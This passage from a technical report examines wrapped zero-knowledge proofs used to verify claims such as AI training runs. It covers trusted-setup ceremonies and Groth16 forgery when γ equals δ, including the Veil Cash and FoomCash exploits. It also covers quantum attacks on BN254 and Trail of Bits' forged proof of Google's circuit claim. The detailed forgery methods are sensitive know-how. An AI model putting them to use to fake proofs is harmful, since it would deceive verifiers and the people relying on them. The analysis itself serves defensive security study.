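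Earlier ceremonies closed each phase with a public random value, often a hash of a recent blockchain block, so that the last participant couldn't influence the result. Kohlweiss and colleagues proved that the setup is sound without this step, at least against attackers who work only by combining published points. They also show that if the parameters pass the ceremony's consistency checks, the proofs are zero-knowledge even if every participant kept their secrets instead of deleting them. A corrupt ceremony therefore poses little risk to a developer's secret weights, but it seriously threatens people who read the developer's claims, because it could allow false claims to be proved.

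### The ceremonies behind RISC Zero and SP1

RISC Zero took its phase 1 from a ceremony for Hermez, a blockchain project that later became part of Polygon. L2BEAT's *RISC Zero* counts 55 participants in that phase and 238 in the public phase 2 that RISC Zero ran for its own circuit. Contributors posted signed statements on GitHub. For example, flaub (2024) signed *Attestation for RISC Zero STARK-to-SNARK Prover MPC Phase 2 Trusted Setup ceremony* as contributor 10 on 7 April, and huaigu (2024) signed as contributor 225 on 8 May, in a file with the same title.

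RISC Zero publishes instructions for checking the ceremony's result. An outsider compiles the circuit's source code, then uses a program called snarkjs to confirm that the ceremony's record matches that circuit and the phase 1 file. The company suggests allowing 32 gigabytes of memory for this. The outsider can then compare each contribution's hash with the statement on the contributor's GitHub account. RISC Zero warns that contributors may later delete or edit their statements, so a missing one doesn't prove that anything went wrong. The statements don't prove that a contributor deleted the secret, or that the 238 accounts belong to 238 independent people.

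SP1's Groth16 keys build on Ignition, a ceremony that the blockchain company Aztec ran from October 2019 to January 2020. Aztec's *ignition-verification* reports 176 participants. Succinct's own team carried out phase 2. L2BEAT's *SP1* reports seven contributors to that phase and no public call for others, but it describes an earlier version of SP1, which used a different field. Hypercube's outer circuit is new, so it needed a new phase 2, which probably explains why Succinct's security page lists 18 contributors rather than seven.

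| Wrapper | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RISC Zero, Groth16 | 55 participants (Hermez) | 238, open to the public |
| SP1, Groth16 | 176 participants (Ignition) | 7 from the project; later 18 from several organisations |
| SP1, PLONK | 176 participants (Ignition) | None |

One honest participant is enough, so whether outsiders took part matters more than how many people did. Seven colleagues share an employer and probably some computer systems, so one order from a manager or one break-in could expose all their secrets. A sceptic who joined RISC Zero's ceremony and deleted their own factor doesn't need to trust anyone else in phase 2.

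### PLONK needs one ceremony for all circuits

Succinct recommends PLONK to users who distrust its Groth16 setup. The only secret in PLONK's setup is τ. The setup produces points that hide the powers of τ, and anyone can use them to compute commitments to the polynomials that describe a circuit. If developers change the circuit, they recompute those commitments in public, with no new secret to destroy. This makes PLONK *universal*, although a circuit must still fit within the maximum size set by the ceremony.

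Succinct's documentation says that PLONK "does not require a trusted setup", but this only means that it needs no new one. The proofs still depend on the Ignition participants, and on pairings. Suppose a prover has committed to a polynomial P by publishing a point that hides P(τ), and claims that P(z) = y. If the claim is true, then P(X) − y is a multiple of X − z, and the prover can commit to the quotient Q. The verifier uses a pairing to check that

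P(τ) − y = Q(τ)·(τ − z).

PLONK removes the danger of a badly run phase 2, but its proofs are larger and slower to produce. A prover who knows τ can still forge proofs by choosing any false y and dividing by τ − z to solve for Q(τ).

### Forging a proof from the ratio γ/δ

To show that a Groth16 proof reveals nothing, cryptographers show that someone with the setup's secrets could produce an equally convincing proof without any private inputs. They pick A and B at random and solve the equation for C. That argument for privacy is also a recipe for forgery, and a simpler version of it needs only the ratio γ/δ. The forger sets

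A = α, B = β, C = −(γ/δ)·I.

The right-hand side of the check becomes

e(α, β) · e(I, γ) · e(−(γ/δ)·I, δ).

The last two pairings contribute I·γ and −I·γ in the exponent, which cancel, leaving e(α, β) on both sides. The forger can copy the points α and β from the verification key and compute I from any public inputs, so the attack takes a few operations on the curve.

In the toy circuit, suppose a forger claims to know a fourth root of 90. The public input gives I = 40, and the forger uses the ratio 9/10 to set C = −36. The check is then 2 × 3 = 6 + 40 × 9 − 36 × 10, which is true, although the forger never used a fourth root or the polynomials U, V and W. In a wrapper, the public inputs include hashes of a program and its output, so a forger could attach any output to any program without running it or making a STARK proof.

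A verifier could reject every proof in which A equals α, but the forger can easily disguise the points. For any random k and r, the points

A′ = k·A, B′ = (B + r·δ)/k, C′ = C + r·A

pass the check whenever A, B and C do. The disguised forgery has exactly the same distribution as an honest proof, so nobody can search an archive of old proofs for fakes.

With γ set to 1, the ratio is 1/δ. The participants in phase 2 could compute it if they all kept their factors and pooled them. A large quantum computer could also compute it from the published points. If nobody contributes to phase 2, δ is also 1 and everyone knows the ratio.

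### Veil Cash and FoomCash

zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* is a first-hand account of two such cases, since a member of the firm's team carried out one of the withdrawals that it describes. Both projects had built their verifiers with snarkjs. When snarkjs creates a key file for a circuit, it sets γ and δ to the same base point, as placeholders. A separate command then multiplies δ by a random factor. The developers of Veil Cash and FoomCash exported their verification keys without running it.

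With a ratio of 1, the forgery reduces to C = −I, which only requires changing the sign of one coordinate of I. zkSecurity reproduced the mistake with a circuit that proves knowledge of two factors of a number. The firm forged a proof for 999 without supplying any factors, and snarkjs accepted it. Ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the problem, because honest proofs also pass when γ equals δ.

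Veil Cash ran a privacy pool on Base, a blockchain linked to Ethereum. Users deposited 0.1 ETH at a time and later withdrew it with a proof that they had made a deposit, without revealing which one. To prevent a second withdrawal of the same deposit, each proof included a one-time number as a public input. Around 20 February 2026, an attacker invented 29 of these numbers, computed I for each, set C to −I and withdrew 2.9 ETH in one transaction. According to *Default Settings* on Rekt, a site that reports on cryptocurrency thefts, the attacker later returned the money. An auditing firm had reviewed Veil Cash, but its review did not cover the verifier contract.

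FoomCash, a lottery on Ethereum and Base, had the same flaw and held far more money. Ten forged proofs withdrew 99.97% of its tokens on Base, and thirty withdrew 99.99% on Ethereum. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* puts the total at $2.26 million. Decurity, a security firm, had emptied the Ethereum contract to get ahead of thieves, and it returned $1.84 million and received a $100,000 fee. The zkSecurity team member emptied the Base contract and kept about $320,000 under a bounty that FoomCash had offered to anyone who could take the funds. With Decurity's fee, the project lost about $420,000. zkSecurity's account gives a total of about $1.4 million. zkSecurity had a stake in how people saw the affair, but anyone can check its algebra, and its post includes the commands to reproduce the faulty key.

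zkSecurity asked another security company, Dedaub, to search Ethereum-compatible blockchains for similar keys. The search found no other affected Groth16 verifier with significant recent activity or funds. zkSecurity also says that auditors often don't get to see how a client deploys its code, and that it will now insist on reviewing this.

Comparing γ with δ detects only a setup in which nobody ran the contribution command. A developer who runs it once, alone, gets a key in which the two points differ, and can still forge proofs if they keep the random factor. That key looks the same as one from a ceremony with hundreds of participants, so a recipient also has to check the ceremony's record.

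### The recipient never sees the inner proof

A sound setup guarantees only that the prover knew private values that satisfy the outer circuit. In a wrapper, those values are the inner proof, so the recipient can't inspect it to see which program ran or which software checked the earlier proofs. The recipient has to establish this from outside the inner proof, using the outer circuit's verification key, the vk_root, and the hashes of the program's key and its output.

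If the prover chooses the verification key, the vk_root or the program's key hash, an accepted proof may not prove what the recipient thinks it proves. Code4rena reported a flaw of this kind in pre-release SP1 code, where a cheat could supply their own vk_root and so their own list of recursion programs. The flaw affected both the Groth16 and the PLONK verifier. The pairing equation doesn't catch this, because the verifier computes I from the cheat's root. Every constraint in the outer circuit also holds, because a program from the cheat's list did accept the earlier proofs.

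The cheating prover doesn't need setup secrets or have to break any cryptography. The final proof is valid but proves a worthless statement. The result is as serious as when γ = δ, because the prover can attach a false output to a genuine program, but this flaw is much easier to fix. Code4rena recommended that each verifier compare the supplied root with the genuine one, and SP1's published verifier now does. To fix γ = δ, Veil Cash and FoomCash would have had to complete phase 2 and deploy new verification keys.

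Code4rena also suggested that callers could check the exit code and the nonce against expected values. A recipient who copies the program's key hash from the prover lets the prover choose the program. It is safer to compile the published source code and compute the hash from that, although this doesn't protect against bugs in the program.

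## What a quantum computer breaks in a wrapped proof

A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to recover the secret numbers behind a Groth16 setup from its published points. The computer's owner could then forge wrapped proofs on a laptop. No existing machine is large enough, but researchers cut the estimated size needed several times during 2026.

### How Shor's algorithm finds a hidden number

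Suppose Q = kG, where G and Q are public points and k is secret. Finding k is the *discrete logarithm* problem. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* that the best general attack using an ordinary computer takes a number of steps that is about the square root of the field size, which is 2¹²⁷ for BN254.

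A quantum computer can hold a register in a *superposition* of many values and do the same arithmetic on all of them at once. Reading the register returns only one value, so an algorithm must first make the useless values cancel out. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gives the steps for elliptic curves.

1. Put two registers, u and v, into a superposition of all possible pairs.
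2. Compute the point uG + vQ. Since Q = kG, this equals (u + kv)G, so raising v by 1 and lowering u by k gives the same point again.
3. Apply a Fourier transform to u and v. It turns this repeating pattern into sharp peaks, much as Fourier analysis of a sound picks out its pitch.
4. Measure both registers. The result is a pair (c, d) in which d = kc, modulo the number of points in the group.

An ordinary computer then divides d by c. In a toy group of 13 points with k = 10, the measurement might give c = 4 and d = 1, because 4 × 10 = 40, which is 1 modulo 13. Dividing 1 by 4 modulo 13 gives 10. In practical circuits, the relation between c and d holds only approximately, but Schrottenloher says one run still yields k more than half the time.

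Step 2 takes nearly all the computation. For a 256-bit curve, the circuit handles 16 bits of u or v at a time by looking up one of 65,536 precomputed points and adding it to a running total. This would take 32 additions, but known shortcuts reduce the number to 28. The part of each addition that takes the most computation is a division modulo the curve's prime.

### One logarithm is enough

When γ is 1, as in most ceremonies, the forgery from the ratio γ/δ requires only δ. An attacker can recover δ with one successful run of Shor's algorithm on δG, a point in the first group. The public proving parameters have to include this point because honest provers add a random multiple of it to A, which lies in the same group. The verification key also contains δ as a point in the second group, but coordinates there are twice as long and quantum arithmetic would take more resources.

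After that, the forger no longer needs the quantum computer. The forgery requires neither a program run nor an inner proof, so the STARK's 96 or 98 bits of security don't protect the recipient. Comparing the vk_root with the genuine one doesn't help either, because the forger can supply the genuine value. δ also fits in 32 bytes, so the quantum computer's owner could sell or leak it to any number of other forgers.

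Babbush and colleagues call this an *on-setup* attack, in which one quantum computation on fixed public parameters creates a backdoor that ordinary computers can use from then on. Their other two categories are attacks on individual keys, either while a payment is waiting for confirmation or at any time after a key becomes public. Much of the public discussion is about whether a quantum computer could steal a Bitcoin payment within ten minutes. But a wrapper's parameters can stay the same for years, so a machine that needed months to attack them would do almost as much damage as a faster one.

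Other logarithms can affect many circuits at once. Someone who knows τ can also forge Groth16 proofs, and every project that starts from the same phase 1 file has the same τ unless it adds its own randomness. Someone who knew the τ from the Ignition ceremony could also forge SP1's PLONK proofs. A new ceremony would not prevent this, because Shor's algorithm would work on the new points too.

Developers of deployed systems accept this analysis. Succinct's *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto* says that proofs posted to Ethereum rely on primitives that a quantum computer could break, and that a forged proof could make fraudulent transactions look legitimate. The developers of Zcash, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, reached a similar conclusion about two of their older payment pools. Their specification says that computing a single discrete logarithm is enough to attack both, according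 to *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* (Ivezic, 2026), a consultant's commentary on quantum risks to proof systems.

### How large a machine it would take

Physical qubits have errors too often for a long computation, so designers combine many of them into one *logical qubit* and correct its errors continually. A *Toffoli gate* flips one bit if two others are both 1. These gates take many extra qubits and operations under error correction, and their number largely determines the running time.

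In March 2026, Babbush and colleagues, a Google-led team, estimated the resources needed to compute one discrete logarithm on secp256k1, the curve behind Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures. One of their two circuits needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. They calculated that either could run in 18 to 23 minutes on fewer than 500,000 physical superconducting qubits with an error rate of one in a thousand. Litinski's design, the best earlier one for speed, needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and 9 million physical qubits on different hardware.

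The Google-led team kept its circuits secret, but Schrottenloher published circuits in June that use fewer gates and about 1.5% more qubits. Häner and colleagues (2026), whose team includes researchers from the quantum-computer company IonQ, then reduced the gate count of Schrottenloher's circuits to about 40 million.

| Estimate for secp256k1 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million |
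| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | about 1,210 | 72 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | about 1,460 | 58 million |
| Häner and colleagues | about 1,450 | 40 million |
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 2 billion |

The circuit in the July 2026 preprint by Luo and colleagues uses the fewest qubits. They store the intermediate values of the division more compactly, and they measure a register partway through so that they can reuse it. *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (2026) notes that the same group's April version needed 1,333. The July circuit needs about 22 times as many gates as the smaller Google circuit. At Google's assumed speed, 2 billion gates would take eight to nine hours. That would be too slow to intercept a payment but would make little difference to someone attacking a verification key.

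A long run also needs very reliable qubits. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) measures a run's size by multiplying its qubits by its Toffoli gates. For a run with 1,457 qubits and 39 million gates, the product is 57 billion, so the error rate per logical qubit and gate has to be well below one in 57 billion. The paper splits the work into 102 runs of 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million gates, each of which reveals part of the key. The largest run is 3.87 times smaller by this measure, but the runs together use about 1.2 billion gates.

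The number of physical qubits needed depends heavily on the hardware. Babbush and colleagues say that about 100,000 superconducting qubits might be enough if they had long-range connections that nobody has yet demonstrated in a superconducting device. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives a much lower figure for a different type of qubit. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) covers secp256k1 as well as RSA, and describes a third design that would factor a 2,048-bit RSA key in 3.14 days with 22,593 qubits.

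### How far the estimates apply to BN254

These estimates are for secp256k1, whose prime is just below 2²⁵⁶, which makes it easy to reduce numbers modulo that prime. BN254's prime doesn't have this form, so reduction takes more work.

Schrottenloher's circuits for an arbitrary 256-bit prime are the best published guide to the resources needed to attack BN254. They use the same number of qubits as the secp256k1 circuits and about 1.5 times as many Toffoli gates, or 106 million for the smaller circuit and 84 million for the faster one. Luo and colleagues' formula for an n-bit prime gives 823 logical qubits when n = 254. Babbush and colleagues didn't estimate the resources for BN254, which they call alt_bn128, but expected them to be only moderately higher than for secp256k1. A machine that could break Bitcoin signatures could therefore probably break the wrappers too, or would need only a small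 improvement to do so.

Switching to a larger curve would gain little time. By the estimates of Babbush and colleagues, breaking a 1,024-bit curve would need almost 5,000 logical qubits and about 64 times the running time, or about a day instead of 23 minutes.

BN254 is also weaker against ordinary computers than its size suggests. A pairing moves the logarithm problem from the curve into a finite field of about 3,000 bits, since e(δG, H) = e(G, H)^δ, and some attacks in that field are much faster than the general one. Cryptographers once rated the curve at 128 bits of security. *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (Kanno and Wahby, 2026), a draft internet standard, rates it at no more than 100 bits because of an attack from 2016, while Zellic's *BN254 security level*, an auditor's note, estimates 102. An attack at either level is still far beyond practical reach, and both figures are close to the security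 level of the STARKs inside the wrappers.

### Where hardware stands

Ivezic's August 2026 account cites an experiment by QuEra, which makes neutral-atom quantum computers, with 448 atoms and up to 96 logical qubits. The error-correcting code had distance 4, so it could correct only one physical error at a time. An attack on BN254 would need roughly ten times as many logical qubits, with far better protection against errors, to run tens of millions of gates.

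In *Quantum-Safe Zero-Knowledge for Privacy*, an IBM Research talk, Seiler (2026) expected machines with 200 logical qubits that could run 100 million gates by 2029. Such a machine could run about enough gates for Schrottenloher's circuits but would have only a sixth of the qubits they need. For the circuit by Luo and colleagues, it would have about a quarter of the qubits and could run about a twentieth of the gates.

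Demonstrations on small curves may give little warning of attacks on full-size ones. Babbush and colleagues argue that a quantum computer design could overcome its main engineering problems before anyone uses it to break even a 32-bit curve, and that 256-bit curves could be broken soon afterwards. The attack circuits are also improving. Guang and colleagues report that entrants to ECDSA.Fail, a public contest for point-addition circuits, have cut the product of qubits and gates for one addition by 86%.

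### Why hash functions hold up

Shor's algorithm works because elliptic-curve points can be added, which creates the repeating pattern in step 2. A good hash function has no such pattern, so a quantum attacker has to use general search methods. Grover's algorithm searches N possibilities in about √N steps. Finding an input that hashes to a given 256-bit value takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts on an ordinary computer and about 2¹²⁸ steps with Grover's algorithm.

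A Merkle tree depends on *collision resistance*, meaning nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. IPTF's *PQ Threat Landscape*, from an Ethereum privacy group, says that a 256-bit hash keeps about 170 bits of collision resistance against quantum attack. That figure is too high, because an ordinary computer can find a collision in about 2¹²⁸ steps. The best-known quantum method takes about 2⁸⁵ steps, but it needs a quantum-readable table with about 2⁸⁵ entries, which is far beyond any foreseeable machine. A 384-bit hash would raise the number of quantum steps to 2¹²⁸.

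The proof's random checks also lose some of their security margin. A cheating STARK prover can keep changing a commitment until the Fiat–Shamir hash produces spot checks that miss the error. Against a STARK rated at 96 bits, this takes about 2⁹⁶ attempts, or 2⁴⁸ steps with Grover's algorithm. Those steps have to run one after another, so at a microsecond each they would take about nine years. Babbush and colleagues call it "fantastical" to assume that a quantum computer could calculate even one SHA-256 hash that fast. Using a hundred machines would make the search only ten times faster.

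Designers can restore the security margin by using roughly twice as many spot checks, which would about double the proof's size, and by drawing the random test points from a larger field. This works because each extra bit of security doubles the work for an ordinary attacker and still multiplies it by about 1.4 for a quantum one. Using larger curves would not protect pairings in the same way, because the running time of Shor's algorithm grows only as roughly the cube of the curve's size in bits.

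The usual random-oracle proofs assume that an attacker queries the hash one input at a time, but a quantum attacker can query it on a superposition of inputs. Chiesa, Manohar and Spooner showed in 2019, according to Ivezic, that a suitable STARK-like proof stays sound under such queries. Block and co-authors later proved the required property for FRI and a model of Plonky2, but only sketched the argument for RISC Zero. Nobody has yet shown that complete products, with their recursion and their exact use of the hash, meet all the conditions.

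The inner STARK therefore probably survives, but this helps the recipient of a wrapped proof only if somebody kept a copy.

### Published proofs keep their secrets

A quantum computer couldn't extract the private inputs from a Groth16 proof either. In the toy circuit for a fourth root of 81, the private number could be 3 or −3. With τ = 5, α = 2 and δ = 10, the first point hides A = 29 + 10r if the number is 3 and A = 47 + 10r if it is −3, where r is the prover's random number. If an attacker finds that A = 49, then r was 2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Both values exist in the finite field, where 0.2 is the inverse of 5, and the prover was equally likely to pick either, so A doesn't reveal which number the prover used. B doesn't reveal it either, and C adds no information because it is determined by A, B and the public inputs.

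This secrecy doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve, so no later advance can undo it, as long as the prover chose the random numbers properly and didn't keep them. Encrypted data doesn't have this protection. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, warns that attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer, and no upgrade can make those copies secret again. If a developer sent its weights to a proving company under elliptic-curve encryption, an eavesdropper who recorded the transfer could eventually read them, even though the wrapped proof would reveal nothing.

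### What an old verifier would accept

In a mid-2026 analysis of quantum risk in deployed proof systems, which Ivezic discusses, Andreas Renz distinguishes two kinds of damage. In *forward forgery*, a verifier that still uses the old key accepts new false proofs. In *retroactive trust erosion*, genuine old proofs lose weight as evidence, because a forger could now produce proofs that look the same.

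Developers can stop forward forgery by switching off the old verifier. Renz recommends running the old and new verifiers side by side for a limited period, checking the same public inputs. Ivezic adds that developers should publish an end date, and that the overlap is useful only before quantum computers can break the pairing-based proofs. After that, a system that accepts either kind of proof also accepts forged pairing-based ones.

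Renz calls the threat "collect now, forge later", by analogy with storing encrypted data to decrypt later. Ivezic objects that there is nothing to collect, because the verification keys, verifier code and proofs are usually public already. He prefers "trust now, forge later", which he already uses for digital signatures, because the danger lasts as long as people trust the old verifier. His term suits wrapped proofs better, because a forger needs only the public parameters, not any earlier proofs.

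### Which parts can be replaced

Renz also classifies systems by what a quantum computer does to their cryptography and how hard it is to change the verifier.

| Effect on the cryptography | What developers can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural break | Redesign the system, because the broken assumption is part of the verification rule | Groth16, Halo 2, Bulletproofs |
| Replaceable component | Swap the polynomial commitment and keep the equations | PLONK with pairing-based commitments |
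| Quantitative loss | Use larger hashes and more spot checks | STARKs, Plonky2 |

Halo 2 and Bulletproofs need no trusted setup, but they also rely on discrete logarithms. Developers could replace PLONK's commitments with hash-based ones, though they would still have to write and audit a new prover and verifier.

On the second scale, a system is *upgrade-ready* if there is a defined way to replace its verifier, *upgrade-constrained* if replacing it requires difficult coordination, and *upgrade-blocked* if it can't be replaced. Renz labels a Groth16 verifier in an upgrade-constrained system "total collapse".

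The Groth16 wrapper in a zkVM can be replaced, although Groth16 itself can't be repaired. It is only the last stage of the pipeline, so developers could remove it and deliver the preceding STARK without changing the training program or the claim. Whether they can do so in time depends on who runs the verifiers. An auditor can install new software in an afternoon, but a blockchain contract with no upgrade mechanism will accept forged proofs for as long as people use it.

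Protecting against quantum computers can require replacing the commitments as well as the proof system. Ivezic cites a Zcash specification's warning that quantum attackers could forge coins even if the network adopted quantum-safe proofs, because Zcash's commitments to the coins also depend on elliptic curves. A training claim could have the same flaw. If a developer committed to a dataset with a curve-based commitment, a quantum computer could find a second dataset that matches the same commitment, and even a sound STARK would then be weak evidence of which data the developer had used. A SHA-256 commitment avoids this problem.

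Renz estimates that specifying, building, auditing and deploying a replacement takes three to five years. Zcash completed an emergency upgrade in about two months in 2026, but it kept its existing proof system. If Renz is right, developers have to start years before a suitable quantum computer exists, without knowing when that will be.

### Is an early proof still good evidence?

A defender of wrapping could reply that a proof verified in 2026 should remain convincing forever, because no quantum computer capable of forging it existed at the time.

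If someone checked a wrapped proof in 2026 and kept a record they trust, a quantum computer built later doesn't undermine that check, because it doesn't change how the developer made the proof. The proof is weaker evidence for someone who first sees it later. Suppose that in 2040 a publisher sues a developer over its training data, and the developer produces a wrapped proof, supposedly from 2026, that the training run excluded the publisher's books. The curve points in the proof don't show when it was made. If quantum computers can break BN254 by then, the developer could have forged the proof the week before.

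The developer would need separate evidence that those exact bytes existed in 2026. A timestamp signed with an elliptic-curve key wouldn't be enough, because a quantum computer could forge the signature. Ivezic argues that a blockchain whose consensus has remained intact can still show that it accepted a proof before the break, and that the problem is most serious for proofs stored without such a record. The verification key also needs a reliable date. Otherwise, even without a quantum computer, the developer could run a new setup alone, keep δ and present the resulting key as an old one.

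A reliable date helps only if nobody had a quantum computer capable of forging the proof at that time. This is a safe assumption for 2026, because the best public experiments are still far from being able to run even the smallest known circuits for the attack. It will become less safe for later proofs, and there may be no announcement when that happens. Babbush and colleagues think the first sign of such a computer could be an attack on a blockchain. A proof from the early 2030s could therefore be much weaker evidence, even if its date is beyond dispute.

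Institutions that keep proofs as records will have to choose between accepting any proof that was valid under the verifier in use when the developer issued it and requiring every proof to pass the current verifier. The first rule works only if they can establish when each proof was issued. Under the second, a wrapped proof is no longer accepted once its verifier is replaced, and the developer has to prove the claim again from the original data or from a saved STARK.

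## A wrapped proof in public use: Google's claim about a secret quantum circuit

When Babbush and colleagues published their estimates for breaking elliptic curves in March 2026, they kept the quantum circuits secret and released two wrapped proofs about them. An organisation could similarly claim measured properties of an AI training run it won't publish, and outsiders could check the claim with a small proof. Less than three weeks after the estimates were published, a security firm produced a proof of an impossible circuit that passed the same check as the original proofs.

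Gidney (2026), who co-wrote Google's paper, describes the secrecy as a compromise in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. Gidney had found the more efficient method about a year earlier and meant to publish it, but others objected that the details might help attackers more than defenders. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, add that an estimate without evidence could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. They urge other research teams to publish proofs in the same way.

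### From a secret file to a public output

The secret input was a file listing a circuit's gates in order. The circuit adds two points on secp256k1, the step that takes up most of Shor's algorithm. Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, but this one uses only gates and measurements that an ordinary program can follow bit by bit. A checking program written in Rust ran inside SP1 and did four things.

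1. It computed a SHA-256 hash of the file and put the hash in the public output, along with the limits that the circuit had to meet.
2. It fed the file to SHAKE256, a hash function with output of any length, and used the result to choose 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input, compared each result with the correct sum and counted the gates that ran.
4. It stopped with an error unless every result was right and the counts were within the limits.

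The authors wrapped SP1's STARK in Groth16 to get a proof that was both short and zero-knowledge. Secrecy probably mattered more than size, because readers download the proof from a research archive, where an extra megabyte makes little difference. The authors acknowledge the irony that a quantum computer of the kind their paper describes could forge the proof.

The recipient gets the circuit's hash, the limits, the proof and a verification key that identifies the compiled checking program. The claim's meaning depends entirely on what that program does.

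### What 9,024 tests can show

The test inputs come from a hash of the file, so the prover can't choose them directly but can change the file and try again. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding gates that don't affect the arithmetic still changes the hash. A prover could keep adding such gates to a faulty circuit until the hash produced tests that the circuit passed.

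There must be enough tests to make that search infeasible. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes all 9,024 tests with probability 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. The proof therefore supports the claim that the circuit is right on at least 99% of inputs, which is enough for Shor's algorithm, but it gives much weaker support for any stricter claim. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) describes a circuit from a public contest that was right on 99.81% of 100,000 random inputs. Such a circuit would pass 9,024 tests about once in 31 million attempts, so a determined search could succeed. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take roughly ten times as many tests.

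The paper's headline figures also go beyond what the program checked. The smaller circuit had a limit of 2.7 million Toffoli gates for one addition. A full attack needs 28 additions, each with about 197,000 more gates for table lookups, which makes 81 million in total. The authors round this up to 90 million. Extending the count from one addition to a full attack relies on published methods, and the estimate of 500,000 physical qubits relies on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built.

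Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* criticises the paper for not explaining how errors build up over the whole attack. If every addition put 1% of the points in the wrong place, about a quarter would be wrong by the end. By the paper's own reasoning, the algorithm would still succeed most of the time. The consultancy objects more broadly that outsiders can verify a claim Google chose, but can't examine the circuit for other mistakes or improve it.

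### A circuit with no Toffoli gates

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, published in April 2026, presents a proof with better figures than either of Google's.

| Proof | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 17 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 17 million |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 | 8.3 million |

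Google's verification code accepted this 356-byte proof under the same verification key as the originals. The proof's claim was impossible, because without Toffoli gates a circuit of this kind can do little more than flip bits and add them modulo 2, which isn't enough to add points on a curve.

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits made the forgery by giving Google's program his own private file, which exploited two errors in the program. The file records each gate's type as a number, and the program never checked that the number was valid. Ryan found invalid numbers that made the program carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it. His circuit had nearly 6 million Toffoli gates, but the program reported none.

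The other error was that the program didn't stop a gate from overwriting one of the bits that control it. Quantum gates can't do this because they have to be reversible. Without that check, Ryan's circuit could erase bits whenever it needed space. Even then, his first working version used 1,288 qubits, and he had to redesign its division step to get below 1,175.

Trail of Bits thinks Google probably left out the memory-safety checks to save proving time, since every check adds cycles and some would have run millions of times. The incentive to leave out checks would be far greater in a program that verifies a training run.

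SP1 and Groth16 worked as designed. They proved that Google's program had accepted a file with a particular hash, which was true. The STARK without the wrapper would have proved the same thing.

Google corrected the program and revised the paper on 17 April. The verification key depends on the compiled program, so the correction also changed the key, and any verifier that accepts the old key still accepts forgeries.

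### Why the scientific result stood

The forgery made Google's original proofs nearly worthless as evidence, since nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they exploited the same errors. But it gave no reason to think the circuits were faulty, and Google could prove its claim again with the corrected program.

Stronger support for Google's claim came from outside the proof. The circuits that Schrottenloher published on 1 June need either 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates for one addition, or 1,446 qubits and about 1.9 million gates. He tested them on random inputs, but his simulation replaced exact arithmetic blocks with ordinary functions instead of running every gate. The contest circuit that was right on 99.81% of inputs uses 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million Toffoli gates. The teams count gates and test correctness somewhat differently, but anyone can now inspect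 circuits of roughly the claimed size.

Gidney hadn't expected the secret to last the year. Google's team had already published the main idea in a paper on another quantum algorithm, and Schrottenloher found it there. Gidney now thinks such results should be published openly. One of his reasons is that a proof reveals that a solution exists, which can be the hardest thing for rivals to find out. A developer who proved that a strong model needed only a tenth of the usual compute would give competitors the same kind of hint.

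### Three places where a proof can fail

Trail of Bits attacked the program that defines the claim. Ivezic points out in *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* that a proof can also fail because of a flaw in the proof protocol or in the mathematical assumption it relies on.

On 3 March 2026, OtterSec, another security firm, published *Unfaithful Claims*, which describes protocol failures in six proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. All six had the same kind of flaw in the Fiat–Shamir step. The hash that produces the random challenge has to cover every value that later checks depend on. Each system left out some of these values, so a prover could see the challenge first and then choose those values to fit it.

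Suppose the true totals from two parts of a computation are 3 and 5. To save work, the verifier combines them with a random challenge r and checks that

first total + r × second total = 3 + 5r.

A prover who must commit to false totals before seeing r will almost certainly fail. If the hash leaves out the totals, the prover can first compute the challenge, say r = 4, which makes the right-hand side 23. The prover can then claim totals of 11 and 3, because 11 + 4 × 3 = 23. OtterSec showed that such errors let a prover "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

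Each fix took one or two lines of code. Four of the teams responded within a week, while Ceno's fix took about four months and arrived two days after OtterSec's post. Ordinary tests miss these errors because they run an honest prover. Research papers usually describe the interactive protocol and leave programmers to decide what goes into the hash. The mistake was already well known, and according to Ivezic, Trail of Bits had documented it in 2022 under the name Frozen Heart.

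SP1 and RISC Zero weren't among the six, but Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security* reports that Succinct fixed a vulnerability in SP1's proof system with version 4. Wrapping a proof doesn't protect against an error in the inner system.

| Place of failure | Example | Remedy | Would removing the wrapper help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | Trail of Bits' forgery | Correct the program, retire the old key and prove the claim again | No |
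| Proof protocol | OtterSec's six systems | Correct the prover and verifier, then prove the claim again | Only if the error is in the wrapper |
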